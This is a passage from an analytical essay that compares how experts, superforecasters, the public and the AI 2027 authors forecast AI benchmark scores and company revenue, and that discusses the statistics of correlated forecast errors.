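Four errors are positive, but two are tiny. The group clearly underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. Its largest error was about half the size of Hypermind's on MATH in 2022, even though progress on these tests was also very rapid.

The median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because it pooled two sets of answers with opposite errors. Epoch AI found that the median before o3's announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, while the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but Epoch AI's evaluations determined the outcome. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was about 18.7%, so respondents who started from 24% believed that AI was further along than the official measure would show.

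The error in the OSWorld forecast has doubled since the first published evaluation, because Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Epoch had called the forecast fairly close based on the earlier figure. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live data from the web, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests. The RE-Bench result is also weak, because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at only five of the seven problems. Other strong models might have scored higher.

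Faults in SWE-bench Verified may explain why it was the exception. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. In February 2026, however, an OpenAI audit found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored below the median forecast of 88%, so the forecasters may have judged AI progress correctly but not accounted for the faulty tests.

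Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five tests, 81% of these intervals contained the result, and the share ranged from 70.0% on Cybench to 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified. That is good calibration, though only about 130 to 150 people gave usable intervals for each test, and they were probably the more careful forecasters.

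### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group gave higher forecasts on tests such as FrontierMath, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, with an average score of +0.059 against −0.014 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate.

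The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion, because 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. It can't show how accurate the forecasts of people who think it is a century away would have been. People with long timelines don't necessarily forecast low benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, expects advanced AI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmark scores are a poor guide to how close it is.

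Some people with very short timelines did well. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios and forecasts of advanced AI, listed its staff's ranks in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. The list includes only staff who agreed to publish their names beside their forecasts, so it may make the group look more accurate than it was. Relative to other respondents, Vollmer's weakest forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench. All three had expected too much progress on those tests. They did particularly well on Cybench, where most people had expected too little progress.

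The largest error in the survey was in the forecast of the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue scaled up to a year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. With up-to-date figures it would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8 times from the corrected starting figure. Even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

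But they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. People who expected AI to transform society soon underestimated its revenue and overestimated public concern about it, so their general enthusiasm can't explain both errors.

### LEAP's three groups

LEAP allows a more direct comparison between the groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panellists answer five or six questions about once a month and can win prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median time spent per survey was 90 minutes for superforecasters, 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

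The experts again overlap with the rationalist-linked forecasters. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave the panellists with these ties less weight to match the invited population, the combined forecasts barely changed, so effective altruists alone probably don't account for the experts' position on these questions.

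Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. The organisers measured this by combining all the experts' distributions into one and splitting its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into the variance within individual forecasts and the variance between their means. Suppose Ana expects a score of 30% and Ben expects 50%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. Their means each lie 10 points from the overall mean of 40%, so the variance between them is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total.

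#### FrontierMath

Panellists forecast scores on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 in the summer of 2025. They saw a starting score of 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had achieved in Epoch AI's evaluation. The superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts'.

| Forecast for | Experts' median | Public's median | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
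| End of 2030 | 75% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was 9.7 points too low, and the public's was 13.7 points too low. The experts' miss was not extreme, because the median expert gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%. But three-quarters of the experts had medians of 37.5% or lower, so most of them erred in the same direction. The typical member of the public gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 35%, and the result was well above that.

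The AI Digest respondents, who had shorter timelines, had forecast the same measure for the same date at least five months earlier, and their median of 40% was far closer to the result. This is the clearest comparison between the two panels. However, the AI Digest respondents had started from OpenAI's score of 24% for o3, while the LEAP panel started from 19%, so some of their advantage may come from the higher starting number rather than a better understanding of AI. By August 2025 Gemini 2.5 had scored 29%, two points below the LEAP experts' median for the end of the year.

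The later forecasts are harder to judge because the 94% score comes from Todd's comparison of October 2026, after FrontierMath had changed. Its makers published a corrected version in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of its problems. LEAP's rules require an evaluation on the original version if anything other than the addition of Tier 4 has changed. On that version, a system that correctly solves a problem with a faulty answer key gets no credit, so the official score could be well below 94%. Such errors may also have lowered the 2025 score of 40.7%, in which case the panel underestimated AI by even more than the table shows.

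#### LiveCodeBench Pro

For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, LEAP asked only about the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts made from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

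The benchmark's problems change over time, and the 33% refers to the set for the third quarter of 2025. That set had 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A reader pointed out under the post that the four best models had earlier solved one each, or three different problems in total. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two of the 15 problems. A miss of three problems still shows that the forecast was too slow, though it sounds less dramatic than reaching a 2030 forecast five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the 33% as the minimum outcome for the question, even if scores on later sets are lower.

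Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems in the same set. That doesn't match the institute's figure, so 33% is the safer minimum. He also says his own forecast of 23% for 2026 was well above the averages of the experts, the superforecasters and the public. If so, all three groups' average forecasts were at least ten points too low.

#### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. An 80% time horizon of three hours means the AI succeeds at four in five tasks that take an expert three hours.

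In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

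The public's median was therefore too low with nearly eight months left. The experts' median was still 18 minutes above the record and the superforecasters' 24 minutes above it, so that result does not show whether either group's forecast was too high or too low. Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April, but METR did not publish the score until May, when the survey was almost over. Most panellists probably answered without seeing it.

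On a related question, the superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on this measure, though in the XPT they had expected slower progress on every AI question described earlier. The panel also answered a question about AI's impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. Over that period, the superforecasters' average answer on a ten-point scale of technological importance rose by 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the experts.

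#### A Millennium Prize problem

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts, superforecasters and the public also gave similar answers to a mathematics question that did not involve a benchmark score. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's claim about Navier–Stokes, all the groups will have been surprised, but perhaps by less than the 10% suggests. Many sceptical panellists pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so their low figures for 2027 partly reflected the time it takes to verify a proof.

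### A scenario as a forecast

*AI 2027* is a detailed story of how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027, ending with systems far more capable than people. Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. They belong to the rationalist-linked group, and the story contains enough numbers for them to check it against events.

Todd calls the scenario a modal forecast, meaning the single most likely path, and says it came earlier than the authors' median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. Scoring the scenario as a forecast is therefore reasonable, at least for Kokotajlo's view at that time.

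*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the project published the scenario. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but it reached that level by October, after about six months. By that simple calculation, the valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

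They did similar calculations for 15 predictions and found that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged the results by category so that computing power, which accounted for seven of the predictions and was mostly on pace, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. The forecast for the end of the year from the AI Digest survey was also too high. Lifland helped run that survey and wrote part of the scenario, so the two forecasts are not independent.

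The authors' result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve they compare it with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Readers who had relied on the graph would think the authors had forecast much faster progress than occurred, although the model itself was about right.

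Their forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research also scored badly, mainly because they lowered their estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025. One of them made the same point in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts and added that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

The scenario's revenue figures were too low from the start. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The gap was much wider by September 2026, when the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Anthropic had already passed the $55 billion forecast for the leader at the end of that year.

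Todd reports a later estimate that things have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project made both estimates of its own work, and they may rest on different predictions, so the rise from 65% isn't a clean measure of acceleration. The scenario was too fast overall by both estimates, but closer to events than one might expect of a story about rapid change.

### Todd's ranking of the groups

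Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared the groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. He thought only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly, since events they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

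LEAP's results support only part of this order. The public expected slower progress than the experts on FrontierMath and METR's time horizon. But Murphy and colleagues found that the experts and superforecasters largely agreed. The superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall, though their median for the time horizon was higher than the experts'. The XPT's superforecasters did worse than its AI experts on all three benchmarks, so Todd's order of those two groups fits the 2022 questions better than the newer ones.

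Todd also seems to have mistaken the date of one of his own forecasts. He writes that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but LEAP's question was about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was for the end of 2025, it was 8.7 points too low, about the same as the experts' error. If he meant the end of 2026, it would be 62 points too low, given the score of 94%.

His comparison also covers the use of AI at work. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of their work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panellists had seen a starting figure of 2% from an early version of a research paper, and Murphy and colleagues note that a newer version implies about 4.1% for November 2024. The forecast may therefore have been too low because of an outdated measurement, which would be a common shock rather than a shared view that AI would spread slowly.

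Todd's evidence on revenue is stronger. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd admits that his own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of the year may be too high.

His conclusion that almost everyone forecast progress that was too slow fits the AI Digest survey less well, because its respondents were about right on two benchmarks and too fast on a third. *AI 2027* was also too fast on most things except revenue, although it was not written by the head of an AI company.

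### Forecasts about virology

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and biology experts both underestimated AI's ability on a virology test, a clearer case of a shared mistake. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could help people in biology.

The AI Digest respondents made a similar error. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise this rating from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many respondents thought that AI would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI knows of no evidence that they were wrong. But OpenAI's rules also allowed a high rating if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and respondents had underestimated that possibility.

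These errors concern related but different things. A system might correctly answer a test's questions about laboratory work, but a beginner might still fail to carry out its instructions. OpenAI's rating is also a company's judgement about its own models, and the direction of an error on a yes-or-no question means little. The virology forecasts are better evidence that the groups erred in the same direction, because the biology experts and superforecasters judged the same test.

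### The direction of each group's errors

The last table combines the results. Some of the forecasts are for dates still to come, and can be judged now only because AI has already passed the median forecast. This biases the table towards "too slow", as it did the list of researchers' milestones. Of LEAP's three benchmarks, only FrontierMath at the end of 2025 avoids this problem.

| Question | AI Digest respondents | *AI 2027* | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
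|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2025 | About right | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Too fast | Too fast | – | – | – |
| Cybench, 2025 | Too slow | – | – | – | – |
| OSWorld, 2025 | Too slow | – | – | – | – |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | About right | – | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | – | – | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |
| METR 80% horizon, end of 2026 | – | – | Undecided | Undecided | Too slow |
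| Virology test | – | – | Too slow (biology experts) | Too slow | – |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 or 2026 | Too slow | Too slow | – | Too slow | – |
| Public concern about technology, 2025 | Too fast | – | – | – | – |

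## What error correlation can and cannot show

LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all underestimated progress on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Whether this is much stronger evidence of a shared mistake than one group's error would be depends on why all three erred in the same direction.

### The parts of an error

One can write a group's directional error on a question as a sum of three parts:

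error = b + s + n

Here b is the common bias, which every group has on every question. The common shock, s, is the part of the outcome that no group could have foreseen. It is the same for every group on a given question, but it varies between questions and averages zero in the long run. The group's own noise, n, comes from things like an out-of-date forecast or a mistake with the input tool, and it also averages zero.

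Suppose the groups' bias b is 3 points and an unexpected breakthrough adds 20 points to a score. A group with noise of −2 then underestimates the score by 21 points, and a group with noise of +4 underestimates it by 27. Someone who sees only these two errors can't tell whether the groups' bias is 3, 0 or 23 points. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, similarly consider it arguably impossible to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event.

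Error correlation doesn't detect a constant bias that forecasters share, because the calculation subtracts each forecaster's average error, which removes the bias. These are the errors of four invented forecasters on four questions.

| Forecaster | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average error | Correlation within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +8 | +12 | +8 | +12 | +10 | 0 |
| Ben | +8 | +8 | +12 | +12 | +10 | |
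| Carla | −20 | −4 | +6 | +18 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Dev | −18 | −6 | +8 | +16 | 0 | |

Ana's and Ben's forecasts are too slow every time, but their errors are uncorrelated, while Carla and Dev have almost perfectly correlated errors and no bias. The average error therefore indicates a bias, and the correlation determines how many independent pieces of evidence that average contains.

### Why groups miss together

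In 2021 the Hypermind crowd, Samotsvety, Lifland and Steinhardt all knew that the best score on MATH was 6.9%, but not what Google would publish the following June, so they would probably have missed in the same direction even without a shared bias.

Suppose b is zero, the shock has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each group's noise has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the correlation between two groups' errors is 100/125 = 0.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, three groups will all be too slow on a question about 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their errors were independent. If one group is too slow, there is a 69% chance that the other two are as well, so the second and third misses add little evidence.

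Groups that reason differently can still make very similar forecasts. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's estimate as a weighted average of several cues, such as medical tests or a stock's past performance, plus random error. Two experts' estimates correlate more strongly when there are more cues, when the cues are correlated with one another and when the experts weight them similarly. They correlate less when each expert relies heavily on a few cues or makes larger random errors.

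Suppose two forecasters both rely on the current record on a test and recent progress on other tests. One gives the record two-thirds of the weight and recent progress one-third, and the other does the reverse. If the two cues are uncorrelated and neither forecaster makes random errors, Broomell and Budescu's formula gives a correlation of 0.80 between their forecasts. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the forecasts correlate at 0.93. A superforecaster who starts from the current record and a researcher who starts from the general trend could therefore arrive at similar numbers, and their agreement would not show that they had the same theory of AI progress.

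Broomell and Budescu also collected correlations from real experts. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their estimates correlated at 0.60 on average. In other fields, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting. Estimates can also correlate because they all follow the true values, so these correlations may overstate how much the experts shared errors.

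Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, describe judges who share a starting belief and one piece of public evidence, and who each have some private evidence. Suppose the public evidence about next year's score points to 20%, the private evidence averages out at the true value of 50%, and everyone sensibly gives their own private evidence a quarter of the weight. The average forecast is then 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 = 27.5%. Adding more people doesn't change this average, because each one counts the public evidence again. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, also note that a simple average gives too much weight to what everyone knows.

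Palley and Soll's remedy is to ask each person to also predict the average of everyone else's forecasts. In the example, people would predict an average of about 21.9%, because they know the public evidence but can only guess at other people's clues. The real average is 5.6 points higher, which shows that the private clues favour a higher forecast. Dividing the exact gap by the weight of a quarter gives 22.5 points, and adding this to the average of 27.5% recovers the 50%. An organiser wouldn't normally know the weight, so a real correction would be rougher. Still, Palley and Soll found in several studies that their method could significantly outperform the simple average.

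### The limit on averaging

Suppose J forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and each pair of them correlates at ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

As J grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches ρσ². In the earlier example, σ² is 125 and ρ is 0.8, so this limit is 100, the variance of the common shock. A typical error falls from 11.2 points for one group to 10.4 for the average of three, and adding more groups can't bring it below 10. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the groups share.

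If the errors were independent, the average of n forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal shows how many independent forecasters J correlated ones are worth:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In this formula, n stays below 1/ρ however large J becomes. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), in which Clemen and Winkler called the upper limits "remarkably low".

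| Number of sources | Worth, at ρ = 0.2 | Worth, at ρ = 0.5 | Worth, at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If three groups' errors on MATH have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts together provide little more information than one group's. By the same formula, the thirteen forecasters at *Time* provided about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters. A second source adds the most information when its errors differ from those of the first, even if it is less accurate on its own. In *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) recommends either training experts so that their opinions are relatively independent or combining their opinions with a method that allows for the dependence.

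In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts from geopolitical tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and used more of the group's information. The XPT's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. Noise reduction alone could explain that gain, so it isn't evidence that the crowd avoided a shared error.

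Seeing other people's forecasts makes the problem worse. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports experiments on Estimize, a site that collects forecasts of company earnings. When randomly chosen users could not see others' forecasts, their consensus was more accurate, and the site began hiding forecasts in November 2015. AI forecasters mostly make their forecasts in public, as Lifland and Steinhardt did.

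### One advance, many tests

A better general-purpose language model raises scores on MATH, on MMLU and at the olympiad, so the outcomes of these questions are correlated too. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives medians for four tests. The probability that all four results come out higher is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if the tests are independent, but 1/5 if each pair of surprises has a correlation of 0.5.

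Suppose the surprise on each of the four tests is A + U, where A is the general advance in AI, the same for all four, and U is luck specific to that test. If A and the four Us are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero, half the variance of each surprise comes from A, so any two surprises correlate at 0.5. A result beats its median when A + U is above zero, which means U is greater than −A. Because the curve is symmetric, −A is a fifth draw from it. All four results beat their medians exactly when −A is the lowest of the five draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is 1/5.

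If forecast errors are jointly normal and the errors on any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all K results fall above the median is 1/(K + 1). Ten results in a row above the median would then happen once in 11 times, compared with once in 1,024 if the tests were independent. Clemen and Winkler's formula applies to questions as well as to forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, it implies that four tests provide as much information as 1.6 independent tests, and that any number of tests would provide no more than two independent tests would.

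Measuring the real correlation would take many more years of results, but assuming a correlation of 0.5 gives a sense of how much to discount the record. All three of the XPT's benchmark results beat both groups' medians, which would happen one time in eight if the tests were independent and one time in four if they were correlated. For the superforecasters, all three also landed at about the 80th percentile or higher, and the correlation raises the probability of that from 0.8% to about 5%. On Hypermind in 2022, both MATH and MMLU landed above the crowd's 95th percentile, and the probability of that rises from one in 400 to about one in 80. This would still be rare for a calibrated crowd, so the correlation weakens the evidence against Hypermind's intervals but doesn't remove it.

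Even a tiny correlation between questions matters when there are many of them. Prieto's audit of 32 Metaculus benchmark questions found an average outcome percentile of 63, with an interval of 52 to 74. An average correlation of only 0.01 or 0.02 between the questions would widen that interval enough to include 50. The evidence that the crowd overestimated the number of papers is stronger, because the correlation there would have to be about 0.4 to have the same effect, but a general slowdown in publishing could well produce a correlation that high.

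Forecasts made on one day for successive dates, such as the Hypermind crowd's four for MATH, also tend to have correlated errors. If each year adds an independent surprise, the error for 2025 includes all the surprises that went into the error for 2024. The four errors then have an average correlation of about 0.7, so the crowd's four misses on MATH provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent questions.

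### Bias, information and noise in superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues split the errors of real forecasters slightly differently, into bias, noise and partial information, which is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster has picked up. In their example, a forecaster must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads. Someone with no evidence should say 25%. Someone who learns the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and those changes reflect information. A forecaster who wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who hears the result of an unrelated toss and adjusts to it adds noise.

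They applied the method to the Good Judgment Project, the 2011–2015 tournament in which Tetlock and Mellers identified the first superforecasters. The yes-or-no questions stayed open for at most 180 days and concerned possible changes, such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. Change occurred on about 19% of them. Thirty days before the questions resolved, untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change, while superforecasters showed little bias. The average squared error was 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.19 for untrained individuals. Lower noise accounted for about half of the difference, lower bias for about a third and better information for the rest.

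On short-run geopolitical questions, superforecasters did not strongly tend to expect things to stay the same. Their low forecasts for AI benchmarks therefore need an explanation specific to AI or to questions that run for years instead of weeks. Superforecasters did become more biased than ordinary teams about ten days before a question closed, because they pushed their forecasts of unlikely changes too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were competing for first place, since lowering a 5% forecast to almost zero slightly improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen. A ranked contest on benchmark records could similarly reward betting that nobody will publish a new record before the deadline.

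The method assumes that questions are independent, given each group's bias, information and noise. Satopää and colleagues tested this on more than 1,200 pairs of questions for each experimental group, and found an average correlation of 0.12 between people's forecasts on the two questions. That figure measures whether people who forecast high on one question also forecast high on another, not whether the outcomes surprise everyone together. The questions ranged from bond yields to the Syrian civil war, so shared surprises were probably rare. A set of questions about language models would fit the assumption much less well.

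### Telling a bias from a shock

One way to distinguish a bias from a common shock is to score forecasts over periods that don't overlap, because a bias persists from year to year and a shock should not. If the common shock has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average error over T independent periods has a standard deviation of 10/√T points. A bias of 5 points would then take 16 periods to reach the usual threshold of two standard deviations. From 2021 to 2026 there were about five years of benchmark forecasts, enough to detect a bias of about 9 points. Adding more tests in the same year reduces the effect of luck specific to each test, but not the effect of a general advance that year.

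Economists have faced this problem before. According to *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, a review posted online, studies from the 1970s and early 1980s found that economists' forecasts were inaccurate and biased. One of these studies, from 1978, used forecasts from three people. In the 1990s, researchers had surveys with more people and more frequent forecasts, and they came to think that consensus forecasts had very little bias, although they still disagreed about individuals' forecasts. The early studies may have mistaken a few large shocks for bias, or forecasters may have improved in the meantime.

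Shocks may also persist. If AI progress speeds up one year and stays fast, forecasters who don't adjust will predict too little progress again the next year. The first miss may be bad luck, but the second is avoidable because the speed-up is public by then. Repeated errors in one direction are therefore stronger evidence of bias when the forecasters had already seen the earlier outcome, as with Hypermind's second miss, on MMLU. But Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted too much progress on MATH that same year, which would have been unlikely if all forecasters shared a large bias.

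Another check is to look at forecasts on subjects that advances in language models can't affect. A forecaster who generally expects too little change should also underestimate change in hydrogen prices and robotics. Forecasts that expected too much progress in climate technology, laundry-folding machines and adversarial CIFAR-10 count against such a tendency. But they can't show whether errors about language models came from a bias specific to that field or from an unexpected advance in it, because neither would cause errors about hydrogen prices. Separating the two requires forecasts on areas of AI that depend on different advances, and few questions outside benchmarks have resolved.

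The most direct check is to compare people who had the same information when they made their forecasts. Both groups faced the same outcome, so subtracting one group's error from the other's removes the effect of a shock that surprised everyone. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's forecasters had at least as much information about MMLU as Metaculus's, yet their median was about 9.5 points lower. The shock can't explain that gap, so the shock and any bias that both crowds had can account for about 4 points of Hypermind's 13.9-point error.

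Subtracting the shared shock also removes any shared bias, so this comparison can reveal only mistakes that some group avoided. Every known forecaster did badly on MATH in 2022, which fits equally well with nobody being able to foresee Minerva and with everyone having the same blind spot. Extrapolating the recent trend provides a comparison that doesn't depend on opinions about AI. For June 2023, this would have given 85.1% on MATH, which was 15.5 points too high. On MMLU, adding a full year at the recent pace to Steinhardt's starting estimate of 74.2% gives 88.6%, which was only 2.2 points too high and closer than any of the crowds. Because extrapolation beat the forecasters on MMLU but did much worse than they did on MATH, it doesn't show that they ignored an obvious signal.

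Picking out one accurate forecaster after the event doesn't prove much either. If twenty equally skilled forecasters have independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest forecast will typically be about 9 points above the group average. If the result is surprisingly high, that forecaster will look insightful. The comparison is fairer when people choose the competitors in advance, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with their olympiad bet, or when the same people do better repeatedly.

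### Which questions people count

The choice of questions can produce a pattern by itself. If a perfectly calibrated crowd answers twenty unrelated questions, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will land above the crowd's 95th percentile. Someone who writes only about that question will report correct numbers but wrongly suggest that the crowd badly underestimated progress.

Later accounts of the Hypermind contest focus on its two largest misses, MATH and MMLU, which also makes the next year's forecasts look better than they are. If a large error is partly luck, the next error on the same test will tend to be smaller even if nobody has learned anything. Forecasters did learn from Minerva's score, but the smaller errors of 2023 are weaker evidence of skill than equally small errors on new tests would be.

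Organisers have reason to ask about tests that laboratories compete on, because people want to know about them. Competition raises scores, but if nobody attempts a test, its record stays the same and forecasts of progress on it look too fast. A list of famous benchmarks leaves out most of these unattempted tests, so it would tend to make forecasts look slower than they would in a random sample of AI questions.

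The same result can also decide forecasts in several contests. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU decided the Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt forecasts for June 2023, so treating these as separate findings would count one outcome three times. The XPT questions for 2024 came later, but models built on the same advance decided them.

Scoring every question on a list fixed before anyone knows the answers avoids selection bias. The four Hypermind tests, the XPT's 38 resolved questions and the Metaculus tournament all come close to this standard, and each includes errors in both directions. The accounts that forecasters read are more selective, so a much-repeated surprise becomes evidence that all the groups share. It can raise all their forecasts together, and if progress then slows, they will all overestimate it.

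## Assumptions the groups may have shared

If several groups relied on the same mistaken premise, people from more than one of them should have given it as a reason. The premise should also have turned out false, and it should lead to errors on the questions they missed, in the direction they missed. Suppose Ana, a superforecaster, and Ben, a machine-learning researcher, both forecast a score of 30% on a test because they think nobody will pay for a larger model. The actual score is 58%, from a model no larger than the last one. Their shared premise was true, so something else caused their error.

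Most forecasters left little evidence of their reasons. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 left mainly numbers, and only a few dozen of the 345 people who forecast Cybench scores for AI Digest explained their forecasts. Without written reasons, one can only check whether the forecasts are consistent with an assumption. That is weaker evidence that the forecasters held it, because different assumptions can lead to the same number.

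### Larger models, same methods

Hendrycks and colleagues stated this premise most clearly in 2021. Their smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4% on MATH, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%. At 1.5 points per fifteenfold increase, a model would need about 22 more such increases to reach 40%, which is how they arrived at their estimate of 10^35 parameters.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported one alternative to making models larger, which was to train them on more mathematics. A 0.1-billion-parameter model that first trained on exercises did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not. Having models write out their working before answering was less successful. The largest GPT-2 model's score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes led to errors in later steps. The paper suggested that written solutions might help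 once models made fewer mistakes.

Google's Minerva used all of these ideas a year later. Its developers started with PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens (fragments of words) from scientific papers and web pages, keeping the formulas intact. They showed it four solved problems so it would write out its steps, then had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Voting works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. The table gives the MATH scores that Lewkowycz and colleagues reported at each stage.

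| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
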